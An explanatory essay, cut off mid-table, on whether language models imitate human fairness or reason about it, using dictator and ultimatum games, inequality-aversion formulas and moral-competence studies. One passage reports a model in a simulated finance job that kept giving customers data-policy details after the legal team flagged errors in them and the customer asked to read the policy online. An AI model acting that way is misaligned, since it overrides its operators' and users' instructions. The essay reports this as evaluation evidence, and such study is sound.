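# Do language models imitate human fairness or reason their way to it?

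## How fairness is measured in people and in language models

Large language models are the programs that produce text for chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People now ask them to recommend or make decisions, including decisions about how to share something. For example, a model given $10 to share with a stranger might offer $5 and write that this is fair.

People would usually take that answer as a sign of a sense of fairness if a person gave it. It is harder to interpret from a language model, because the model learned to write from a vast amount of human text in which people often split things evenly and call it fair. The model may have reproduced a familiar answer, or it may have applied a principle to the facts of the request and would have offered a different amount if the facts had been different. Both processes would produce the same $5 offer and the same explanation here, so a difference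 would show only in a less familiar case, such as one where an equal split is plainly unfair.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, report an experiment in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed dividing $10 equally with another player, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The reason it gave was that an equal division would maximise the two players' total utility and give both an incentive to agree. An even split can therefore come from caution about rejection as well as from fairness. Economists found the same ambiguity in human subjects decades ago, and they use two standard games to deal with it.

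### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) decides how to divide a sum of money with another player, who has no say. *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (Lehtinen, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the players are anonymous to each other, the money is a windfall (often $10), and the dictator may choose any division. A purely self-interested dictator keeps all of it, because the recipient cannot retaliate and anonymity protects the dictator's reputation.

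Many people give something anyway. In the first version, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran in 1986, students could either split $20 evenly or keep $18 and hand over $2, and 76% chose the even split. Dictators gave less in later experiments that let them choose freely. The standard figures come from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 129 papers. As Lehtinen reports, Engel found that dictators gave 28.35% of the money on average, but few gave close to that amount. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half, just over 5% gave everything, and the rest gave other amounts.

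FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one re-examination of this work, by Zhang and Ortmann in 2014. They found Engel's results robust except for the coding of experiments that also let the dictator take money from the recipient.

Human giving also depends on the circumstances. When the recipient is a charity or otherwise deserving, the share of dictators who keep everything falls below 20% and the share who give everything rises above 20%. Dictators who had to earn the money first give less of it. Anyone comparing a model with human behavior therefore has to specify which people they mean and what rules those people played under.

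The ultimatum game adds a reply, with a proposer offering a division and a responder accepting or refusing it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would therefore accept any positive amount. A purely self-interested proposer can work this out in advance and would offer the smallest amount possible, which is one cent if $10 is divided in whole cents. Game theorists call this solution the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is the best one available at every point where that player might have to move.

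In the ultimatum game, both proposers and responders depart from purely self-interested play. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the total on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Araujo and Uhlig, drawing on several such reviews, put the average offer slightly above 40% and the most common offer at half. Responders refuse mainly low offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, note in their review of the human evidence that responders often reject offers below 20% of the total.

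Dictators, who face no refusal, give about 28% on average, compared with about 40% for ultimatum proposers. The difference roughly indicates how much of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid refusal. The figures come from different studies with different subjects, but it is well established that proposers offer more than dictators give.

Instructions and stakes can also affect offers. Andersen and colleagues ran an ultimatum game in villages in Northeast India in 2011, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. They told players in the instructions that a responder who cares only about money should accept anything above zero, and that a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. The average offer was 19%, less than half the usual figure. Proposers also offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Oosterbeek and colleagues found the same tendency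 across their 75 results, but a later meta-analysis by Larney and colleagues (2019) found that stakes had no effect on offers in the ultimatum game.

### A formula for inequality aversion

Economists often describe these choices with a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The player is then supposed to pick the outcome with the highest number. A widely used formula of this kind comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which appeared in 1999. It expresses inequality aversion, the willingness to give up payoff to reduce the gap between oneself and another. For two players, the utility of player i is

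U = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is player i's own money and xⱼ is the other player's. The "max" terms count a gap only when it is positive, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The coefficient α (alpha) is the utility that player i loses for every dollar of being behind. The coefficient β (beta) is the loss for every dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so that α is never smaller than β, and that β lies between 0 and 1, with 1 itself excluded. Someone with a β of 1 would be prepared to throw a dollar away just to shrink a lead over somebody else, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

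A dictator with $10 and a β of 0.6 splits the money equally. Keeping everything puts the dictator $10 ahead, so it is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, while an equal split leaves $5 and no gap, so it is worth 5. With a β of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6, so the dictator keeps it all. The threshold is 0.5 because each dollar given away, up to an equal split, costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent. Nobody in this model gives more than half, since that would mean having less money and also being behind.

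| Amount given | Utility if β = 0.4 | Utility if β = 0.5 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| $2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

As the middle row shows, giving $2 is never the single best choice, whatever the value of β, so the formula predicts that dictators give either nothing or half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute this. In a well-known 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. The formula can be fixed by letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the gap. If, for illustration, the loss is one-sixteenth of the square of the gap, keeping all $10 is worth 3.75 and an equal split is worth 5. Giving $3 leaves $7 and a gap of $4, which is worth 7 − 1 = 6, so this dictator gives $3.

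In the ultimatum game, the responder's decision depends mostly on α. A responder with an α of 0.75 who is offered $2 out of $10 would be $6 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5. Refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses. At an offer of $3 the two options are worth the same, and above $3 the responder accepts. In general, the lowest acceptable share is α / (1 + 2α), which rises with α but never reaches one half.

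A proposer with no concern for fairness who knows that the responder has an α of 0.75 will offer about $3. Only a proposer with a β above 0.5 offers $5 whatever the responder would accept. A selfish proposer who does not know the responder's α may also offer more to reduce the risk of rejection. The same generous offer can therefore come from different motives, so the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, is the better test of a proposer's own concern for equality.

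*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) covers 289 published estimates of these coefficients from 40 articles. The mean was 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. By the formula above, a responder with the mean α would refuse anything below about $2.40 out of $10, which is reasonably close to what responders do. A dictator with the mean β would give nothing, but most dictators give something. Part of this mismatch comes from the formula being linear, and part from averaging over people who differ a great deal. In an earlier working paper version of the analysis, Nunnari stressed that the estimates vary widely between individuals and between studies, and that they are sensitive to the task and the kind of subjects.

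The formula has two further limits that matter when researchers apply it to language models. First, it treats equality as the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for the laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. When one party has worked harder or is in greater need, equality is no longer the obvious reference point. Second, the formula does not explain why α and β are positive. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the coefficients could reflect a direct dislike of inequality or a reaction to other people's good and bad intentions. Researchers can estimate β for a language model from its choices, as they do for a person. The estimate would summarise how the model divides money, but it would not show whether imitation or reasoning produced the division.

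### Where human views of fairness enter a model

Developers train a language model in stages, and human views of fairness can enter at each of them by a different route.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If sentences about two friends and a sum of money tend to continue with "split it evenly", the model learns to give that continuation a high probability. The text also includes advice to children about sharing, arguments about who deserves what, game theory textbooks in which the proposer offers one cent, and research papers reporting that real proposers offer 40%. A pretrained model has therefore been trained on several incompatible answers to the $10 problem, and the wording of a question can make one more likely than another.

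Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on instructions, human ratings or checkable tasks. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This feedback reflects the views of a much smaller group, the raters and whoever wrote their guidelines. If raters tend to prefer courteous and generous answers, the model may become more generous with money as a side effect. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this explains why some models offer more than half. But they tested only finished models and had no versions from before post-training for comparison, so this remains a conjecture.

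Reasoning models get additional training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers reward them mostly on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The question of how much to give a stranger has no such answer, so whatever a reasoning model writes about fairness in its intermediate steps must draw heavily on earlier stages of training. Polachek and colleagues give an example from one such model, DeepSeek-R1. Before choosing an ultimatum offer, it wrote that proposers in many experiments offer around 30–40% to avoid rejection, which brought the human results directly into its calculation.

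### How researchers test a model

Researchers test a model by giving it a written prompt that describes the game and asks for a decision. Araujo and Uhlig used prompts of a few plain sentences. In one version, they told the model that it had $10 to divide between itself and a person. If the person accepted the proposal, each would get the proposed amount, and otherwise neither would get anything. They then asked the model how much it proposed and why. In other versions, another AI model replaced the person, or a human user asked for advice about the user's own $10. The model had to return a rationale and two amounts, and the researchers discarded answers whose amounts did not add up to the total.

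They put each version to each model 50 times, starting from a blank context each time so that no answer could influence the next. Polachek and colleagues used 150 repetitions for every combination of game, stake and initial wealth, and asked for a number with no explanation. Repetition is necessary because a model's answer can vary. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the most probable one. Polachek and colleagues left the temperature at each model's default.

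Because 150 such answers all come from a single model, it would be a mistake to treat them as answers from 150 people. In a human experiment, the dictators who keep everything and those who give half are different individuals, so the spread of results shows how much people differ. The spread in a model's answers depends partly on the temperature. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but no information about how it would respond to a different wording.

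The model also never receives any money, although the prompts that Polachek and colleagues used promise payment in cash, in private, after the experiment. Because they did not have to pay, they could add a stake of 200,000 rupees, ten times the largest in the Indian villages. The lack of payment may matter less than one would expect for the comparison with people, since Engel found no significant difference when human dictators played for hypothetical money. But people who imagine having $10 know what they could do with it, while a model playing on its own behalf has no obvious use for the amount xᵢ in the formula, so it is unclear what the model would give up by sharing. The versions in which a model advises a human user partly avoid this difficulty, because the advice concerns money that a person could spend.

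Finally, a prompt can explicitly ask for imitation. Every prompt that Polachek and colleagues used begins by telling the model to respond as if it were human, which made sense because they were testing whether models can stand in for human subjects. A model that then divides money the way people do has followed the instruction. Araujo and Uhlig did not ask their models to play a character, so their results are better evidence of what a model does by default.

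## What it means to imitate fairness and what it means to reason about it

When a language model splits something evenly, one can ask how it came to favour even splits and how it arrived at this particular one. The first question is largely settled, since language models learn about fairness from human text and human feedback. But that is true of a model that repeats a stock answer and would be equally true of one that works out who deserves what, so it can't be used to determine how the model arrived at a particular split.

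Similarly, two pupils may learn from the same teacher that 7 × 8 is 56, one by memorising the table and the other by adding seven eights. Both give the right answer, and the difference appears only when someone asks for a product outside the table, such as 17 × 8.

### Four ways to arrive at a division

At least four processes could produce a fair-looking offer, and a model might use different ones for different prompts.

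**Recall** means recognising an experiment and giving its known result or textbook answer. In the ultimatum game, that could be the average human offer of 40% or the textbook offer of one cent.

**Choice imitation** means reproducing how people actually divide things, including when they are selfish. A model that perfectly imitated people in the dictator game would keep everything in more than a third of its answers.

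**Norm imitation** means responding to familiar cues by reproducing what human text says one ought to do. People often recommend more generosity than they practise, so a model that imitates these norms could give half in a dictator game, where most people give less. The result depends on the cue. For example, mentioning two friends might prompt an even split, while mentioning an invoice might prompt payment by the hour.

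**Principled reasoning** means applying a general fairness criterion to the facts of a case, so that the choice changes when, and only when, the relevant facts change. The definition leaves open which criterion the model applies and whether it understands fairness or cares about it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set a similar requirement for any AI system that is meant to follow human norms. They require a coherent policy, which means that the system's decisions stay the same as long as the morally relevant features of a situation do, and respond when those features change.

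### Two workers and $100

Suppose two people do a job together, one working three hours and the other one hour, and a model has to divide $100 between them. An equal split gives each person $50, while pay in proportion to hours gives the first $75 and the second $25. Now suppose the prompt leaves out the hours, or instead says that one worker wore a red shirt and the other a blue one.

A model that relies on recall might treat the original case as one of the laboratory studies in which subjects earn money before dividing it, and repeat that study's result. If the hours are removed, the prompt looks more like a standard division problem, for which the usual answer is half. If the model recognises nothing, its answer can't be predicted from recall and must come from some other process.

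A model that imitates people's choices gives the split people usually choose. When the prompt states the hours, that may be 75/25, or something closer to equal if many people feel awkward about unequal shares. Without the hours, people have little basis for an unequal split and would probably divide the money evenly, and few would give someone more for wearing a red shirt. A model that imitates norms could give either answer in the original case, because "share equally" and "pay people for their work" are both familiar advice, and which one it follows may depend on the wording. Without the hours, the prompt cues only the advice to share equally.

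A model that applies the proportional principle gives a 75/25 split in the original case, and the workers' shirt colour should not affect the split. Without the hours, the model can't apply the principle, so it should either ask for them or split evenly because it knows of no relevant difference between the workers.

These three versions expose a rigid habit of splitting evenly, because a model with that habit answers 50/50 even when the prompt states the hours. They are much less useful for distinguishing principled reasoning from good imitation, since people also pay attention to hours and ignore shirts. Stranger versions are needed for that. In one, the prompt omits the hours and the workers wear shirts numbered 3 and 1. In another, the prompt includes the hours but also makes shirt colour relevant, because the employer has promised $20 of the money to whoever wore red for visibility,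 and the one-hour worker did. That worker should get the promised $20 plus $20 of the remaining $80, for a total of $40, and the other worker should get $60.

| What the prompt contains | Habit of splitting evenly | Habit of dividing 3 to 1 when those numbers appear | Pay in proportion to hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours and one hour | $50 / $50 | $75 / $25 | $75 / $25 |
| No hours | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50, or a question about the hours |
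| A red shirt and a blue shirt | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50, or a question about the hours |
| Shirts numbered 3 and 1 | $50 / $50 | $75 / $25 | $50 / $50, or a question about the hours |
| Three hours and one hour, plus the $20 promise | $50 / $50 | $75 / $25 | $60 / $40 |

A model that answers 50/50 in the original case may be following a habit, but it could also be applying a principle of equality, on which everyone who took part gets the same. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that equality, equity, proportionality and procedural justice all count as fairness yet lead to different verdicts about who should get what. The relevant facts therefore depend on the principle, and a test of whether a model is applying equality has to vary facts that matter under that principle. If one worker has already received a $20 advance on top of the $100, equal totals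 require giving $40 of the $100 to that worker and $60 to the other, whereas a model that merely halves the sum it is given will still answer 50/50.

Researchers can also write the principle into the prompt and check whether the model follows it. They then know which principle to expect, but the test shows only that the model can apply a principle on request.

### The facsimile problem

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues call the general difficulty the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses their work, describes it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

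The question of whether models imitate fairness or reason about it rests on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where the co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that splits $10 equally between two strangers performs well by most people's standards, but it shows competence only if it chose that split at least partly because the strangers don't differ in any relevant way.

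The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence", for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and "performance", for the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. When a person performs well, competence is a natural explanation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* disputes inferring competence from performance in language models, because a model can answer a moral question well without the understanding or concern that would normally underlie a person's judgement.

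A failed test can mislead too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct continuation. Similarly, a model that divides the $100 badly might have misread the instructions for reporting the two amounts.

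Haas and colleagues want researchers to test models by trying to prove them incompetent. According to UAB Reporter, they argue that models have already seen the moral questions experts wrote for people, along with commentary on the answers, so researchers need new questions designed so that models can't guess the answers. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to repeat each scenario in different words and formats. They cite a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the questions were multiple choice or asked for a brief open reply.

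Their other main proposal is to build each question with parts that researchers can swap, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should therefore depend on the party but not the day. In the $100 case, the hours are morally relevant and the shirt colour is not.

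Both kinds of swap are necessary because a model that always answers 50/50 would pass every test of rewording. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests stability by checking which features eight models pick out as morally relevant in 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes to a case often altered how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed stable. According to the paper, such tests are better at detecting failure than at certifying success. Positive evidence for principled reasoning has to come from predicted changes, such as when researchers work out in advance that the answer should move from 75/25 to 60/40 and then find that it does.

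Libert and colleagues tested stability and responsiveness together. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, into three simulated jobs that each ended in a yes-or-no decision. In one, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend a paid upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had earlier declined one because of her budget. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times.

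Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost next to nothing and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension, so the model responded to a relevant fact as one would hope. But it also had the largest gap between paraphrases. At one level of stakes in one scenario, its rate of choosing an action differed by 99 percentage points between wordings that kept every relevant fact the same. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one such comparison.

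Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed stability without responsiveness. As an assistant for a financial service, it consistently told customers the details of the data policy, even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. A test that only reworded the scenario would have made this look like a firm commitment to openness.

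There are only three scenarios, and none involves dividing money. But a model's score in one did not predict its score in another, which suggests that it makes little sense to ask whether a model reasons about morality in general. Evidence about how a model reaches its judgments has to come from the kind of case one wants to know about.

Libert and colleagues describe two interpretations of the instability. The model may have an underlying policy, with the wording of the prompt interfering with its expression, in which case imperfect performance hides some competence. Or the model may have no underlying policy and only respond to the wording. Their data fit both interpretations.

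### The parts of moral competence

A test that looks only at the final split treats competence as a single ability. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide it into five, and each has a counterpart in the $100 case:

1. identifying the morally relevant features, such as the hours and not the shirts;
2. weighting them, for instance when one worker did more hours and the other did the harder part;
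3. giving reasons why each feature matters, such as that time spent on a job deserves pay;
4. combining the reasons into an overall judgement, here a division of the money;
5. recognising what further information is necessary, such as whether the workers had agreed on a rate beforehand.

Researchers compared six models with members of the public in two experiments. In each experiment, about 590 people judged pairs of answers without seeing a score or a correct solution. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five abilities. Four of the six did better at identifying relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features: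 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

The reversal could mean that models do well when someone has already picked out what matters for them, or that they had seen the published scenarios before. The second set of scenarios was both new and more cluttered, so the design cannot separate the two effects. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several human answers. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, so the judges may have been poor at recognising good moral reasoning, or there may have been little difference to recognise. Developers have since replaced all six models.

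Most other evaluations make the task even easier. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the views of crowd workers or experts, and almost all used scenarios in which the relevant facts stood out. The prompt about the two workers has the same weakness. It mentions hardly anything except the hours, so even a model with no grasp of fairness has a strong hint to use them.

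In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) take a more favourable view. They reanalysed a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of those points when they wrote such lists, but only 68% to 72% in their ordinary answers. Much of the models' apparent weakness may therefore have come from how they were tested.

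But small models did nearly as well at this task, with Llama 3.2 3B covering 81%. Since a model that small can list most of what philosophers consider relevant, the list is weak evidence that a model would use those considerations correctly in a decision. A model that imitates norms would also produce a good list. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

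Kierans and colleagues formalize the difference between matching people and applying a norm. In their value problem, a model has to predict the distribution P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgement j about a moral question q in a population π. In their norm problem, a model receives a question q and a moral theory T, and has to produce a judgement j and a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of T and the relevant features of q.

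Suppose 60% of a population think the two workers should get $50 each and 40% prefer $75 and $25. A model solves the value problem if it predicts those percentages, which it can do without working out what the workers deserve. It solves the norm problem for proportional pay if it adds the hours to get 4, divides $100 by 4 to get $25 an hour, and multiplies by 3 to get $75. A model can therefore succeed at either problem and fail at the other. Kilov and colleagues make the same point by noting that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

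The value problem concerns people's judgements, so a model could solve it by norm imitation. Choice imitation would instead match how people actually divide the money. A valid derivation is stronger evidence of principled reasoning than a match with people's judgements or choices, but it does not remove the facsimile problem, because a model could arrive at 75/25 by imitation and then reproduce a correct derivation that appeared many times in its training data.

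### The objection that the choice is a false one

Some philosophers and computer scientists would reject the question of whether models imitate or reason. The objection can be put in five steps:

1. People learn fairness from others, largely by copying what those around them do and say.
2. Someone who has learned a principle in this way can apply it to a case that nobody has shown them.
3. Applying a principle to the facts of a new case is reasoning, however the person came by the principle.
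4. Language models have learned principles of fairness from human text, along with many examples of their use.
5. A model that applies one of these principles to a new case is therefore reasoning, even though it learned the principle by imitation.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends a strong version of this view, that some reasoning could consist purely of imitating reasoning principles, with understanding useful but optional. It supports this by arguing that people develop many of their ways of reasoning from the bottom up, by imitating others' behaviour, and often use shortcuts without fully grasping the principles behind them.

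One response is that people and models learn about fairness too differently to be compared. Children learn about it by getting the smaller piece of cake, protesting, and dealing with siblings who protest back. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* stresses that models learn from the written traces of such practices without taking part in them. This difference is serious when asking whether a model cares about fairness or can bear responsibility for an unfair decision. It matters less to whether a model splits money in proportion to hours worked, because an agent that has never been short-changed can still divide $100 in a ratio of 3 to 1.

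It is also unclear whether training on text produces anything as general as a principle. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Researchers have found broad moral categories in the internal activity of models that were never explicitly taught them, which suggests that learning to predict text can produce moral abstractions. But models also adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, a finding known as moral mimicry. This is evidence against a general principle, which should not change with the questioner. And even when researchers can detect a moral category inside a model, the model may not use it in its decisions.

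The objection defeats the argument that a model cannot be reasoning about fairness because it learned everything from human text, since by that standard few people would ever reason about fairness either. But it shows only that a model could take a principle it learned by imitation and apply it to a new case. Whether an actual model does so is an empirical question. People also differ in whether they apply the principles they have learned. Some who say that pay should follow effort, for example, split every bill evenly out of habit.

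Researchers can test how a model reaches its answers, regardless of where it learned to do so. A model that has read a million discussions of fair pay will either take account of the $20 promise in the two-worker case or ignore it, and a researcher can find out which by changing the prompt. This difference remains even under the strong version of the objection. If reasoning is a kind of imitation, a model may have learned to reproduce either a method or just answers, and only the method will give correct results for new numbers. Principled reasoning, as this section uses the term, could equally be described as the successful imitation of a method.

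A model could pass tests of this kind with a large enough collection of habits, each with its own cue, that matched a principle on every case researchers had thought to try. New and stranger cases make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Looking inside the model might help, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that current methods can trace some causal links in smaller models and cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant considerations. A long record of correct predictions would still be useful for judging what a model will do with an unfamiliar request.

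### What each process predicts

Five kinds of evidence can help show whether a model is imitating fairness or reasoning about it. One is resemblance to human choices. Two others come from modifying known games. A disguised game has the same payoffs but a new story, such as an ultimatum game presented as a negotiation over a shared taxi fare. An altered game changes the payoffs but not the story, so that the remembered answer no longer fits. Suppose a refusal in the ultimatum game left the responder with nothing but let the proposer keep their own share. The proposer would no longer need a generous offer to protect that share, and would have much less reason to offer the usual 40%.

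Researchers can also set allocation problems that have no familiar answer. For instance, Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, checked models' divisions of resources against several formal definitions of fairness. Finally, researchers can edit a model's written reasons before it commits to a choice and see whether the choice changes. A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so editing the text may have less effect than the table suggests.

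The predictions are tendencies, and no column is decisive by itself. People respond to the story around a game as well as to its payoffs, so a model that answers a disguised game differently could be failing to recall the original or accurately imitating human choices. A model that reasons from a principle could also closely match human choices if most people followed the same principle. The processes are easier to tell apart when whole rows of results are compared.

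| Process | Resemblance to human choices | Disguised games | Altered games | New allocation problems | Changes to the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Close to published averages or to the textbook solution | Answer may change, because the model no longer recognises the game | Remembered answer persists although it no longer fits | No prediction, because there is nothing to recall | Little effect |
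| Choice imitation | Close, including selfish choices | Answer changes where people's choices would | Answer follows what people usually do in similar games | Answer follows the nearest familiar human behaviour, mistakes included | Little effect, unless people who give the new reasons tend to choose differently |
| Norm imitation | Closer to what people call fair than to what they do | Answer changes with cues such as "friends" or "customers" | Conventional fair answer persists while the familiar cues remain | A familiar rule such as an equal split, even where it fits badly | Choice follows fairness language, even when the new reasons are irrelevant |
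| Principled reasoning | Close only where people follow the same principle | Same answer, provided the story changes no relevant fact | New answer that fits the new payoffs | Answer follows from the principle and the facts | Choice changes only when the new reasons support a different division |

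## Whether a match with human choices shows imitation

Researchers often test language models with games that people have already played, which makes it easy to compare the two. When the results agree, someone who thinks that models merely imitate fairness can argue as follows:

1. Language models divide money much as people do.
2. The best explanation is that they copy human choices from their training text.
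3. The fairness in their choices is therefore copied.

Saying that a model's choices match people's is ambiguous, because they can be similar in their average, in their spread, or in the way they change with the circumstances. A model can match people on one of these and miss badly on the others. Inferring imitation from a match also fails if something other than copying would explain the match equally well.

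### Why a matching average is weak evidence

Suppose 60% of people in a dictator game give half and 40% give nothing, so the average gift is 30%. A model that always gives 30% matches the average exactly, though no person gave that amount. One that always gives half misses the average by 20 percentage points but makes the same choice as most people.

Total variation distance captures this difference by comparing how often each amount occurs:

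distance = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) is the share of people who give x, q(x) is the share of the model's answers that give x, and the sum runs over all amounts. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no amount in common. For the model that always gives 30%, the distance is ½ · (|0.6 − 0| + |0.4 − 0| + |0 − 1|) = 1.0. For the model that always gives half, it is ½ · (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4, so 40% of its answers would have to change from half to nothing to match people's choices.

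This measure ignores how far apart the amounts are, so a gift of 49% counts as no closer to half than a gift of nothing. Another measure is how much the model's gifts would have to change, on average, to reproduce the human pattern. The model that always gives half still scores better on this measure, but only slightly.

| Model | Average gift | Total variation distance | Average move needed |
|---|---|---|---|
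| Always gives 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 24 points |
| Always gives half | 50% | 0.4 | 20 points |
| Gives half in 60% of runs and nothing in 40% | 30% | 0 | 0 points |

In Engel's pooled results from real dictator games, about 17% of people gave half and about 36% gave nothing. The total variation distance from those results is therefore 0.83 for a model that always gives half and 0.64 for a model that always gives nothing, so by this measure the completely selfish model imitates people better.

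### How a single answer can pass for human

In 2024, Mei and colleagues adapted the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, to economic games. Their version draws one choice at random from a model and one from a person, then uses how often people make each choice to determine which is more likely to be human. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, summarise the results for GPT-4 as often different from the most common human behaviour.

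Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, using four newer models and the human data from Mei's study. They collected 100 valid answers from each model in each role. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B all gave more than people did. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more than people did as the proposer.

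GPT-4o passed the Turing test in every game, although it gave exactly $50 out of $100 every time it played dictator. A model passes if its choice looks at least as human as the person's in more than half of the comparisons. With the invented numbers above, a model that always gives half would look at least as human in every comparison, because no choice is more common among people. A model that copied people perfectly, giving half in 60% of runs and nothing in 40%, would look at least as human in only 76% of comparisons, because it would lose whenever it gave nothing and the person gave half. The test therefore rewards a model for always making the most common choice, even if real people vary widely.

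The spread of the answers shows the same problem. Wang and colleagues measured how much choices varied in each game, relative to the range of possible choices. The average across games was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.054 for GPT-4o. Llama had almost the same spread as people but failed the Turing test in two games, more than any other model.

GPT-4o's choices in different roles would also be odd coming from one person. As an ultimatum responder, it was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting such an offer requires an α (dislike of being behind) of no more than about 0.01, while giving half as dictator requires a β (dislike of being ahead) of at least 0.5. These values violate the formula's assumption that α is never smaller than β. The model's choices in each role pass for human separately, but together they would describe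 someone who minds having more than the other player much more than having less.

Even these results depend on the answer format. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts, the models' choices changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

### Matches that depend on the stakes and the wording

The comparison by Polachek and colleagues includes a real case of a matching average that conceals a mismatch. The Indian villagers in the ultimatum experiment offered 19% on average. The ten models' averages ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the villagers with 20%. (The identifiers in the paper's appendix are those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it is uncertain which versions the researchers tested.) The offers at each stake look quite different:

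| Stake in rupees | Villagers | Opus 4.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.2% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 49.7% |
| 200 | 17.4% | 37.0% | 1.3% | 44.3% |
| 2,000 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 42.6% |
| 20,000 | 12.1% | 13.5% | 0.1% | 41.8% |

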